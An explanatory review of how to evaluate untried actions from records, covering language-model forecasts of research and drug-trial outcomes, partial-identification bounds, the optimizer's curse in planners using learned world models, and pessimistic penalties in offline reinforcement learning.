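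On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system got 64.4% right, while majority votes among five experts got 48.9%. Wen and colleagues also tried 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, some written by an AI system. The trained system got 21 right (63.6%). That's encouraging but weak evidence, because random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) have since built a larger set of 11,488 pairs and used it to train much smaller models.

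Models no longer need special training to beat guessing at this kind of task. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation of an agent that proposes its own actions. Three language models proposed and carried out 288 changes to machine-learning programs, and five models predicted the new scores for the 269 changes with usable results. The experiments were new, so no existing text contained their results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction 82% of the time, and its forecasts had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half of their variation with the results. The study did not compare the models with human forecasters.

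Opus 5.5's forecasts were if anything too extreme, since the result averaged about 0.8 units when it predicted a change of 1. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that every model underestimates large changes, because an actual change of 2 units corresponded to a forecast of only about 1.2 from Opus 5.5. But a good forecaster's predictions should vary less than the results when the forecaster is unsure. If results match forecasts on average at every forecast level, the slope of forecasts against results equals R². Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, above its R² of 0.49.

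Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, ran a test that helps to separate analogy from other sources. Their 2,653 records come from experiments that they ran themselves in nine research settings. For five of these settings, they asked Claude Opus 5 to rank 71 changes without seeing any records from the setting in question. They also removed near-duplicates of those changes from the records of the other four settings. A nearest-neighbour program, which averages the most similar past cases, served as a version of pure analogy. The table shows how well each ranking matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

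| Forecaster | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, with records from other settings | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5, no records | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5, with records from other settings | 0.73 |

Prediction by analogy can go wrong, as it did for a variant of Muon, a method for updating a network's weights during training. Similar Muon changes had mostly improved results in the other settings, so the nearest-neighbour program predicted that the variant would improve the result by 0.018 in a setting called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant worsened the result by 0.036. Opus 5, which saw no records, predicted that it would worsen the result by 0.035.

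The model seems to have used the fact that Nanochat already had Muon, which the simple program ignored. But this is a single case that the researchers chose as an illustration. Nanochat is also a public project, so Opus 5's training data might include similar experiments. A language model may also just be better than a simple program at judging which cases are similar.

### How much of the accuracy depends on the action

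A forecast can be accurate without using the action at all. If patients with a certain illness usually improve by a similar amount whichever new drug they get, a model can do well by knowing the illness. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, measured this by hiding the treatment. Models predicted the difference in outcome between the treated group and the comparison group in 878 comparisons from 655 drug trials, once with the full plan of the trial and once without anything that identified the treatment. Koyun scored them by how much of the squared error they removed, compared with always predicting the average effect:

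| Model | Treatment shown | Treatment hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 29% |
| Model trained only on trial records | 21% | 30% |

Sonnet 5 kept about four fifths of its advantage over the average when its prompt didn't name the drug. That part of its accuracy doesn't help a planner choose between drugs for the same patients.

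The gap between the columns understates the models' knowledge of drugs, because other details can reveal the treatment. With the treatment hidden, Haiku 4.5 correctly identified the class of drug 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Sonnet 5's forecasts also changed sensibly with the treatment. When Koyun swapped the two groups, the forecast changed sign in 86% of the cases where the original forecast had shown a noticeable difference. When Koyun substituted an unrelated drug, such as an allergy medicine in a heart trial, the error was 87% larger than with no drug named.

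Koyun couldn't rule out recall for Sonnet 5, because none of the 878 comparisons came late enough. For Llama, whose training data ends earlier, 217 comparisons did. On those, showing the treatment cut the error by only 1%, compared with 10% on the rest. Some of the apparent knowledge of drugs could therefore be memory of particular results, but the sample is too small to tell. (When the prompt also included group labels from the posted results, the figure for the late trials was 9%, but such labels can hint at the outcome.)

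### A new result is not always a new action

Keeping unpublished results away from a model prevents it from recalling them, but doesn't make the action new. Vivalt's sample of papers includes studies of banning phones in schools and of stopping people from buying sugary drinks with food benefits. The results were new, but people had argued about both policies for years and had tried similar ones elsewhere. One of the AI-proposed changes in Bansal and colleagues' experiments was to add a second model and average the two models' predictions, which is a standard technique.

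An earlier study in neuroscience raised the same issue. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) asked models and neuroscientists to distinguish real study summaries from versions with altered results. The models were right 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63% (Neuroscience News, *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*). Bradley Love, one of the researchers, told Times Higher Education that this suggests "a great deal of science is not truly novel" (*AI better at predicting scientific results than humans*).

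A planner needs to know how quickly accuracy falls as actions become less like recorded ones. No published study seems to have measured this for language models. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues took a step towards it by training models on 210 past experiments and testing them at several levels of generalisation. The training improved predictions even for completely unseen studies, but an unseen study can still use a treatment similar to those in the training data.

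The closest measurement comes from models that forecast numerical time series. *CovNovBench* (2026) tests six of them on 88,476 series, including cases where the future treatment takes a value or follows a policy absent from the series' history. Errors were larger for the novel treatments in nearly all matched comparisons, and the models were often little better than chance at predicting the direction of change. Language models might do better because they can also use what people have written about how a treatment works, while these models had only past numbers. The researchers suggest giving forecasters written descriptions of each treatment and its expected effect.

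Language models are probably useful beyond recorded cases, because most new actions work through mechanisms that people already understand, and text covers many more mechanisms than any one firm's log. An economist forecasting a subsidy has to choose a theory and find data that fit it, while a language model can combine facts about computing, human behaviour and the firm's own system in a single forecast. The Muon case and Koyun's swapped groups are hard to explain if models only repeat what usually happens.

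An unsupported forecast reads just like a well-supported one, because a model can answer as fluently with no evidence on how many customers would solve the puzzle as it can with good evidence. Tests disagree on whether its stated confidence falls when it should. Bickley warns that a persuasive forecast may reflect pattern-matching instead of insight into the mechanism, and cites Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett on "illusions of understanding".

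The tests also have a positivity problem, because they mostly contain actions that researchers thought worth trying. An agent's proposals needn't resemble these actions, so a model's average accuracy in the tests may not apply to them. Bansal and colleagues partly avoided this problem by running every change the models proposed, including those they had asked the models to make harmful. That is safe when the worst outcome is a bad benchmark score, but researchers couldn't try every proposed sepsis treatment on patients.

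## Bounding the effect when the data cannot fix it

A theory, a set of shared features or a language model will each give the firm a single figure for an untried action, and that figure looks just as precise when it rests mostly on an assumption. Partial identification instead reports the whole range of answers compatible with the data and the assumptions. For failover, the firm's log alone is compatible with any value from 0 to 100%. The range is narrower for most plans because they use familiar actions in at least some situations, and a fairly weak assumption can sometimes narrow it enough to support a decision.

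### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski published the basic calculation in 1990. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets it out by dividing the population into people who received an action and people who didn't. Records show the size of both groups and the average outcome in the first. They can't show how the second group would have fared with the action. If outcomes have no limits, that missing average could be anything, and so could the overall average. But if every outcome lies between 0 and 1, the missing average does too, so

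$$E[Y\mid A=a]\,P(A=a)\;\le\;E[Y(a)]\;\le\;E[Y\mid A=a]\,P(A=a)+P(A\neq a)$$

The width of the range is the share of cases that didn't get the action. In the firm's log, engineers rolled back in 400 of 1,000 outages and 300 of those recovered, so always rolling back would have fixed between 30% and 90% of outages. Nobody used failover, so its range is 0% to 100%.

These bounds hold even if engineers reserved rollbacks for outages that looked hopeless. If the firm assumes no unmeasured confounding, the range for rollback shrinks from 60 points to a single value, 54%, because engineers sometimes rolled back in both kinds of outage. The same assumption does not narrow the range for failover.

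### The part of a plan that the data cover

Many plans fall between these two cases, because they take a familiar action in situations where nobody has taken it before. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, deal with such plans by splitting their value in two:

$$V(\pi)=\underbrace{\sum_{P(a\mid x)>0}P(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)\,E[Y(a)\mid x]}_{\text{covered}}+\underbrace{\sum_{P(a\mid x)=0}P(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)\,E[Y(a)\mid x]}_{\text{uncovered}}$$

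An analyst can estimate the covered part, which the data identify, with the usual importance weights. The uncovered part isn't identified, so the analyst works out its lowest and highest possible values and adds each to the covered part.

Suppose the firm also runs a payments service. In 70% of its outages, traffic is between 30% and 50% of server capacity, and in the rest it is at 70%. The engineers have often rolled back in the lower-traffic outages, and the service recovered 60% of the time, but they have never rolled back in the higher-traffic ones. An agent now proposes rolling back in every outage.

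The quiet outages contribute 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to the plan's recovery rate. The busy ones contribute between 0.3 × 0 = 0 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. With no other assumption, the plan would fix between 42% and 72% of outages. If current practice fixes 55%, the firm can't tell from these bounds whether the plan is an improvement.

### Using nearby cases to narrow the range

The range of 42% to 72% allows for a rollback that works 60% of the time at half capacity and never works at 70% capacity. The firm might think such a sharp change unlikely. Khan and colleagues express this kind of judgement as a Lipschitz assumption, under which the average outcome can change by at most L per unit of distance between two cases.

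Suppose traffic is measured as a fraction of capacity and L is 0.5, so an extra 10 points of traffic changes the recovery rate by at most 5 points. The busy outages are 0.2 away from the nearest quiet ones, which have a recovery rate of 0.6. The recovery rate for busy outages must therefore be within 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of 0.6, or between 0.5 and 0.7. They contribute between 0.15 and 0.21 to the plan's overall rate, so the plan fixes between 57% and 63% of outages, which is more than 55% even in the worst case.

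With more varied data, every covered case j limits every uncovered case i, and the tightest limits count:

$$\max_j\,\bigl(m_j-L\,d_{ij}\bigr)\;\le\;E[Y(a)\mid x_i]\;\le\;\min_j\,\bigl(m_j+L\,d_{ij}\bigr)$$

Here m_j is the average outcome for covered case j, and d_ij is the distance between cases i and j. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the bounds are clipped to that range. Uncovered cases can't tighten one another's bounds, because the distance from a covered case to an uncovered one through a third is never shorter than the direct distance. Khan and colleagues prove that these are the tightest possible bounds under the assumption, so even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't narrow them.

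Long descriptions can put outages far apart, because small differences add up. Two outages that differ by 0.2 on a single detail are 0.2 apart, but if they differ by 0.2 on each of 100 details, the straight-line distance between them is 0.2 × √100 = 2. With L at 0.5, their recovery rates could then differ by a full 100 points. Long descriptions help with confounding, but they can make these bounds useless unless the analyst knows which details to leave out of the distance.

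### Choosing the rate of change

Everything now depends on L. Khan and colleagues advise against committing to one value in advance and prefer to vary it, which shows how much of the conclusion comes from the assumption. For the payments service:

| Limit L | Busy outages fixed | All outages fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50–70% | 57–63% |
| 1 | 40–80% | 54–66% |
| 2 | 20–100% | 48–72% |
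| 3 or more | 0–100% | 42–72% |

The firm can also work backwards from the decision. The plan's worst case is 0.60 − 0.06L, which stays above 55% if L is below about 0.83. The engineers can then discuss whether going from 50% to 70% traffic could cut the success rate of rollbacks by more than 17 percentage points.

The log gives only a minimum for L, because the outcome may change much faster where there are no data. If the recovery rate had fallen from 70% to 50% as traffic rose from 30% to 50% of capacity, L would have to be at least 1. But if the rate was 60% at every level of quiet traffic, L could be as low as 0, which would mean that traffic makes no difference.

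Suppose that servers start with empty caches after a rollback and can handle only 60% of their normal traffic until the caches fill. Below that level nothing goes wrong, but at 70% of normal traffic the servers collapse again and only 5% of rollbacks work. The plan would then fix 43.5% of outages, below the range of 57% to 63%, and L would have to be at least 2.75 for the range to include that figure. Nobody could detect this threshold from records of quiet periods.

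Thresholds like this are especially dangerous for uncovered cases, because people often stop using an action where they expect its effects to change. If the engineers avoid rollbacks at busy times because they have seen servers perform poorly with empty caches, the gap in the log is a reason to choose a large L. A small L is easier to defend if they are only following an old rule whose purpose nobody remembers.

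### Tests against a known answer

Khan and colleagues tested the method on two datasets in which they could create the gaps and still know the right answer. One was a standard set of 1,299 yeast records in four classes. The action was to guess a record's class, and the outcome was 1 if the guess was correct. The behaviour policy never made a guess that a fitted model gave less than a 5% probability, but the plan under evaluation sometimes did. The researchers drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes.

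The method needs the fitted outcome model to respect the limit L wherever there are data. If it doesn't, no range exists. The table gives the share of samples that passed this check and, for the largest sample size, the share whose range contained the plan's true value to within 0.01:

| Limit L | Passed, 1,000 records | Passed, 5,000 records | Passed, 10,000 records | Range correct, 10,000 records |
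|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 99.5% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| No limit (Manski) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |

An analyst with 1,000 records would have found nothing wrong with L = 2, but would usually have had to reject it with 10,000. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that L is large enough, even where there are data. The result also depends on the model. Khan and colleagues recommend smooth models, because the predictions of tree-based methods such as random forests jump between values and can require a very large L.

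Apart from sampling error, Manski's bounds were certain to hold in this experiment, yet they contained the true value in only 75% of samples of 1,000 records. The covered part of the plan's value is still estimated from the data, and the range does not account for the error in that estimate. Smoothness bounds also need an accurate model of outcomes among the covered cases, which takes a lot of data when there are many features. With eight features, as in the yeast data, halving the worst-case squared error takes roughly 32 times as many records, compared with twice as many for Manski's bounds.

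The other dataset came from Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the company showed visitors featured articles at random. Khan and colleagues took 16,628 visits from a single hour and discarded some to imitate a policy that showed only the more promising half of the articles to visitors who scored 0.5 or less on a feature linked to clicking. They then used the remaining 10,086 visits to predict the click rate if the cut-off were lower. Visitors between the two cut-offs would sometimes see articles that no similar visitor saw in the remaining data.

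Relying on the outcome model alone gave click rates that were too high. With L = 1, the smoothness ranges were narrower than Manski's by 73.5% at a cut-off of 0.25, where 16.8% of the data points violated positivity, and by 91.5% at a cut-off of 0.4, where 4.3% did. For the larger values of L tested, the ranges consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the randomised visits. L = 1 is a weak assumption here, since it allows two visitors at opposite ends of a single feature to have click rates of 0 and 100%.

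The ranges were still wide compared with the click rates. At a cut-off of 0.3, where 10.8% of points violate positivity, the reported narrowing leaves a range of up to 2.3 percentage points. Khan and colleagues imagine a company that will adopt this plan only if at least 4.5% of visitors click. The company can be sure of this from the data only if it assumes that L is at most 0.5, and it would have to justify that assumption from its knowledge of how visitors behave.

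### Changing a pre-trial risk score

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a scoring system that advises American judges about people awaiting trial. One part of the system gives each person points for things like past convictions and flags anyone with 4 or more for risk of violent crime. The rule is deterministic, so everybody with 5 points gets a flag and nobody with 3 points does. Any change to the rule therefore involves a structural violation of positivity.

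The method keeps the existing rule as a fallback. Where a new rule agrees with the existing one, the data identify its results. Where the two differ, the method assumes the worst outcome that the data and a limit on the rate of change allow. It then picks the rule with the best worst case, which is the existing rule unless some change is an improvement even under that assumption.

As an invented example, suppose 6% of unflagged people with 3 points go on to commit a violent crime, and the rate can rise by at most 2 percentage points for each extra point of score. Without a flag, people with 5 points would have a rate of at most 10%. If their rate with the flag is 7%, removing it adds at most three violent crimes per 100 people. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a violent crime is compared with an unnecessary flag. If one crime is as bad as 10 unnecessary flags, three crimes are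 as bad as 30, so removing 100 flags does more good than harm. If one crime is as bad as 40, three are as bad as 120, so the change could do net harm and the old rule stays.

Using data from a field experiment, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, for a wide range of assumed costs, the method could safely improve parts of the system by classifying people as lower risk. When avoiding violent crime was the main concern, the method kept the existing rule for the flag.

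Such a change is "safe" only in the sense that the method controls the probability of ending up with a worse rule than the existing one, given the chosen costs and the assumed limit on how fast outcomes change. That guarantee would not hold if outcomes jumped at a threshold just above 3 points.

The researchers also report that their analysis was uninformative about several other parts of the system. Bounds like these can exclude nothing if outcomes could change sharply between neighbouring cases. For example, if the probability of a violent crime could change by 1 or more with each one-point change in score, the bounds would allow any rate from 0 to 100%.

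Khan and colleagues compared the two methods on the yeast data and found that Ben-Michael and colleagues' ranges were about 40 to 50% wider. The extra width comes from a cautious allowance for sampling error, which matters less for choosing a rule than for reporting what a rule will achieve.

### When nobody has taken the action

In all these examples, somebody had taken the action in a nearby case. Engineers had rolled back at quiet times, and some people had gone without a flag. The smoothness assumption extends the results for an action from one case to another. If nobody has ever taken the action, as with failover, there are no results to extend. However small L is, it limits only how much failover's recovery rate can vary between outages. The rate could still be close to 0% in all of them or close to 100% in all of them, so the range goes back to 0 to 100%.

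*Partial Identification of Personalized Treatment Response with Trial-reported Analyses of Binary Subgroups* (2022) separates limits on how outcomes vary across people from limits on how they vary across treatments. Bounding the effect of a new action requires a limit on how outcomes vary across treatments.

Such a limit is easiest to defend when the actions lie on a scale. Manski (2023), in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, considers drugs that companies have tested at only one or two doses. He assumes that a higher dose never makes the drug less effective or its side effects rarer, and sets no limit on the rate of change. Suppose 50% of patients fall ill and 5% have side effects on a placebo, compared with 20% and 25% on a dose of 2 units. On an untested dose of 1 unit, between 20% and 50% will fall ill and between 5% and 25% will have side effects. At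 3 units the assumption is much less useful, because anywhere from 25% to 100% of patients could have side effects.

Adding an assumption about the curve's shape can narrow such ranges. In *Policy Learning with New Treatments*, Higbee (2022) used an experiment that offered rural Kenyan households a connection to the electricity grid for 0, 15, 25 or 35 thousand shillings. Higbee considered 15 prices in steps of 2.5 thousand, and assumed that demand falls as the price rises and falls more slowly at higher prices. For example, suppose 40% of households accept at 15 thousand, 20% at 25 and 10% at 35. If we assume only that demand falls as the price rises, between 20% and 40% would accept at 20 thousand. Adding the assumption that it falls more slowly at higher prices narrows the range to between 25% and 30%.

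Higbee then chose prices to keep the largest possible regret low, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available one. The resulting plan gave more than 97% of the population a price that no household in the experiment had been offered, so the experiment can't show how well the plan would have worked.

Restart, rollback and failover have no such order. Manski accepts that when treatments differ in kind, findings about one needn't narrow the range of possible effects of another. The firm could invent a distance between the actions, but it would be useful only if outcomes change slowly along it, and the firm needs some idea of how the actions work to know whether they do. For example, a distance based on how similar the actions' written descriptions are would place "restart the standby servers" close to "restart the main servers", although the two do very different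 things in an outage.

It may as well state that idea directly as a limit on the difference between two actions. If failover and rollback both help after a release by taking the faulty version out of use, the firm might assume that their recovery rates in those outages are within 15 points of each other. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each of them narrows the range. For failover, with each row keeping the assumptions above it, this gives:

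| Assumption | Outages that failover would fix |
|---|---|
| None beyond the log | 0–100% |
| After a release, within 15 points of rollback's 90% | 30–100% |
| At other times, at least as good as rollback's 30% | 48–100% |

The second row rules out the weak world, in which failover fixes 5% of outages, entirely by assumption. An engineer who doubts that the standby machines can carry full traffic will reject both assumptions and go back to the first row. Even someone who accepts them can't tell whether failover would beat the 74% the firm's engineers already achieve.

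## How choosing the best-looking plan favours unsupported ones

So far the firm has judged new remedies one at a time. A planner usually generates many plans, scores them all with a predictor and picks the one with the highest score. A plan can score highest because it is good or because its predicted score is too high, and the largest errors tend to be on the plans with the least support in the data.

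### A hundred plans worth nothing

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all truly worth 0. The predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero for every plan. Their standard deviation is 1 for the 90 plans similar to ones people have tried, and 5 for the other ten, which have no support.

A planner that picked at random would get an average score of 0, which is correct. But the highest of the 90 supported scores averages 2.5, and the highest of the 10 unsupported scores averages 7.7. An unsupported plan has the highest score about 97% of the time, and the chosen plan's score is too high by 7.7 on average.

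The choice does no harm here because all the plans are worth the same. But if the true value of each of the ten were −3, one of them would still come top about 77% of the time. The ten can also be favoured when their errors aren't independent. If they all shared a single error, perhaps because they relied on the same wrong assumption, they would come top about 31% of the time, three times their share of the plans.

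Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give its approximate size for N plans that differ little in reality and have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ:

$$\text{overestimate}\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$$

This is too high for small N, giving 10.7 for the ten unsupported plans. Going from 100 plans to 10,000 raises the overestimate by only about 40%, while multiplying the errors by five multiplies it by five. A few badly supported plans can therefore add more to the overestimate than thousands of well-supported ones.

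As with failover, testing on held-out records doesn't reveal the problem. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) measured this for planners that use a score learned from preferences. In a simulated drawer task, one learned scorer was 88% accurate on held-out comparisons, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true values of the planner's own proposals. For a hopping robot, the correlation was lower on the labelled data (0.08) than on the proposals (0.66).

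### Extrapolation error

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns only from a fixed set of records, ran into this problem years ago. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named it extrapolation error. The methods they studied learn a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, by moving it towards the target

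$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state and γ is a discount on later rewards. The action π(s′) is whatever the system would now choose in s′, usually the one with the highest estimated value. The records may contain no example of it. If its value is too high, the error passes into the estimate for the recorded action a, and from there into estimates for earlier states. If each choice of a maximum adds an overestimate of 1 and γ is 0.99, the total builds up to 99.

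Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard learner on three sets of records from a simulated hopping robot. The learner always did much worse than the system that had collected the records, even when both trained at the same time on the same data. When the records came from an expert, the learner soon switched to actions the expert hadn't taken, and its value estimates grew out of control.

The same errors do less damage when a system can act, because it tries the overrated action, gets a worse result than predicted and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that this correction never happens when the system has only fixed records.

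That may explain a more recent result. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a method called TD-MPC2 on fixed records of Push-T, a task in which a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. It succeeded 12% of the time, while a system that imitated the records succeeded 75% of the time. They suspect that TD-MPC2 chose unfamiliar actions whose effects it predicted wrongly. They had also tested their version on tasks where it could collect its own data, so a programming mistake is unlikely to be the cause.

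### Searching for the model's mistakes

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next from a situation and an action. If it is a neural network, a planner can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the predicted result, then adjust the actions step by step to improve it. This is called gradient-based planning. It moves the actions towards the best predicted result instead of choosing from a fixed list, and may end up where the model overestimates how good the result would be.

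Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured how much further from the goal a plan ended than the model predicted. In a simulated maze, this gap grew as gradient-based planning went on. There was practically no gap with the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best few and samples again near them.

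The obvious remedy is to collect the missing data. Agrawal and colleagues ran the planner's proposed actions in the simulator, recorded what really happened and retrained the model on the results. They compared this with adversarial training, which makes small changes to recorded states and actions, chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible, and trains the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway. The table shows success rates on Push-T and two navigation tasks:

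| Method | Push-T | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient planning, original model | 76% | 80% | 68% |
| Gradient planning, retrained on its own proposals | 76% | 80% | 88% |
| Gradient planning, adversarial training | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Cross-entropy method, original model | 92% | 82% | 92% |

Retraining on the proposals helped in only one task. The researchers doubt that missing data is the main cause of the gap and put more weight on how erratically the model's predictions vary as the actions change. Adversarial training smooths the predictions by assuming that slightly different actions have the same result, without adding new outcomes to the data. That is close to the smoothness assumption behind the bounds in the previous section, and it would presumably fail in the same way at a threshold.

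More varied data did help in *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026), which trained small world models on 206 human demonstrations of Push-T, with or without 6,013 extra simulated runs in which the demonstrator's actions were slightly changed. The two kinds of model predicted the effects of recorded actions about equally well, but for random actions the extra runs cut the error in the block's predicted position and angle to about a third.

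| Measure | Demonstrations only | With untaken actions added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of target covered by the block | 43.8% | 78.4% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and true cost | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Regret when choosing from 256 plans | 7.56 | 2.77 |

Regret here is in units of roughly one pixel. Without the extra runs, planning did worse than imitating the demonstrator with the same network, an approach that covered 72.1% of the target. The extra runs made the planner much better at ranking plans, but it still heavily overrated the ones it chose, predicting 10.9 pixels of progress on average when they achieved 1.2.

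The two studies used different models and planners, so their results don't contradict each other. Pandya's planner searched only small variations on an imitated plan, and the extra runs covered similar variations. A planner that can choose any actions might find new errors after each round of retraining, though neither study tests that explanation.

### Is gradient-based planning to blame?

Sampling can exploit a model too. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) shows a Push-T case in which the cross-entropy method reached a predicted cost of 4.40, below the expert's 4.75, while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. The paper's own planner uses gradients, but it starts from a prediction of what the expert would do, applies a second check to the predicted final state and limits actions to the allowed range. Its average success over four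 tasks was 94.8%, compared with 77.5% for the cross-entropy method. The two planners differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which differences mattered.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) also found no evidence that refining plans by gradient made the problem worse. Every planner's predicted reward was about 2 units higher than the reward it got, and at the shortest planning horizon the gap ranged only from 2.05 to 2.19. How far a search can move from the data probably matters more than whether it uses gradients.

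Planners also fail for other reasons. Jia and colleagues checked whether the model scored a plan known to work above the planner's own plans. In 17 of 20 Push-T failures, it scored the known plan above all 900 of the planner's recorded plans, so the search had missed a good plan. But in all 67 of one model's failures on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, at least one plan the planner had tried scored as well as the known solution or better.

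The scoring rule itself was sound in Metaworld. It separated successes from failures with an accuracy measure of 0.94 when the researchers applied it to real outcomes, but only 0.54 on predicted outcomes, where 0.5 is chance. Searching four times as many plans raised successes on Push-T from 62 to 70 out of 96. In Metaworld it found plans with better predicted scores in 108 of 112 tasks, yet successes went from 45 to 43. (A second model improved from 27 to 34, which could be chance.)

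For each of 168 new tasks in Metaworld, Jia and colleagues took the 30 most relevant stretches of recorded demonstrations. Executing the stretch that the model ranked first solved at most 87 tasks, while executing the average of all 30 solved 127. Picking the top score selects for the model's errors, whereas averaging cancels some of the differences between demonstrations.

Every world model is likely to make such errors. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, call a model exploitable if it ranks a policy above one that is actually better. They prove that for large enough sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the model gets the whole ranking right. The theorem doesn't imply that a planner will pick one of the wrongly ranked policies, or that the loss will be large. They also derive a planning horizon within which the model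 can't rank a policy above a much better one.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The standard reply is pessimism, which scores each plan by a low estimate of its value, lower where the data say less. In the example of 100 plans, the planner could subtract two standard deviations from every score. Supported plans then lose 2 points and unsupported plans lose 10:

| Penalty | Unsupported plan comes top | Average winning score |
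|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 7.7 |
| Two standard deviations | 17% | 0.8 |
| Three standard deviations | 2% | −0.5 |
| Two standard deviations, but the model reports 1 for every plan | 97% | 5.7 |

The last row shows how pessimism fails. If the model also estimates a standard deviation of 1 for the unsupported plans, the planner subtracts 2 from every score and the ranking does not change. The winning plan's score of 5.7 now looks cautious, but its true value is still 0. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats cases where a planner does not use the model's uncertainty estimates as a separate kind of failure. Here, the planner uses the estimates correctly, but they are wrong.

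MOPO applies the penalty at every step of an imagined run. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, first train several neural networks on the records to predict the next state and reward. They then replace the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. Finally, they train a policy by reinforcement learning inside the model, using the reduced rewards. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the policy's value under the reduced rewards can't exceed its real value. They prove that the resulting policy π̂ then satisfies

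$$V(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \max_\pi\,\bigl[V(\pi)-2\lambda\,\varepsilon_u(\pi)\bigr]$$

where V is real value and ε_u(π) is the total of u that the model expects along a run of policy π. The new policy should therefore do at least about as well as the behaviour policy, for which u is usually small.

In practice, Yu and colleagues set u to the largest spread that any of the networks predicted, which they acknowledge may not exceed the true error. This choice still worked well. From records of a simulated cheetah running, MOPO learned to jump while running, with an average return of 4,017. The best recorded run would have scored 1,809 on the new task, and the same method without the penalty scored 2,971. In a similar task with a simulated ant, the penalty raised the return from 14 to 2,531.

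The penalty also improved the average score on 11 of 12 standard datasets. The exception was a set of records from a hopping robot, where the penalty cut the score from 56.0 to 23.7. Simple imitation scored 111.9 on the same records. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since used a penalty of this type on real robots.

### Stopping at the edge of the data

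*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead sets a hard boundary between known and unknown pairs of state and action. It trains a world model, then labels a pair as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be below a set limit. When an imagined run reaches an unknown pair, it moves to a state called HALT, stays there and collects a large negative reward. In this altered model, the large penalty steers the planner's search away from unknown pairs. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar but ends the run, with no further reward.

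A soft penalty lets a planner take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground, as Yu and colleagues note, while HALT rules this out. But the hard boundary makes it easy to see what the planner might lose. With unlimited records and a perfect search, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;E\!\left[\gamma^{T}\right]$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward in a step and T is the number of steps before the best policy first does something unknown. With γ at 0.99, the factor γ^T is 0.007 if that takes 500 steps and 0.90 if it takes ten. If the first action is already unknown, as failover is, the factor is 1 and the bound equals the whole range of possible values. The guarantee then excludes nothing.

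### The coverage condition that remains

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain more generally what pessimism can and can't fix. Their argument is easiest to follow for a single choice. Let m(a) be the true value of action a and m̂(a) its estimate, and suppose each estimate has a margin Γ(a) at least as large as its error. The planner chooses the action â with the highest value of m̂(a) − Γ(a). If a* is the best action, then

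$$m(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat m(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat m(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\ \ge\ m(a^*)-2\Gamma(a^*)$$

The outer two steps hold because no error exceeds its margin, and the middle one holds because the planner preferred â. The regret is therefore at most twice the margin of the best action, however uncertain the other actions are. Without the penalty, the same reasoning gives a limit of Γ(a*) + Γ(â), and â may well be the most uncertain action. For a plan with many steps, the margins add up along the path that the best policy would take.

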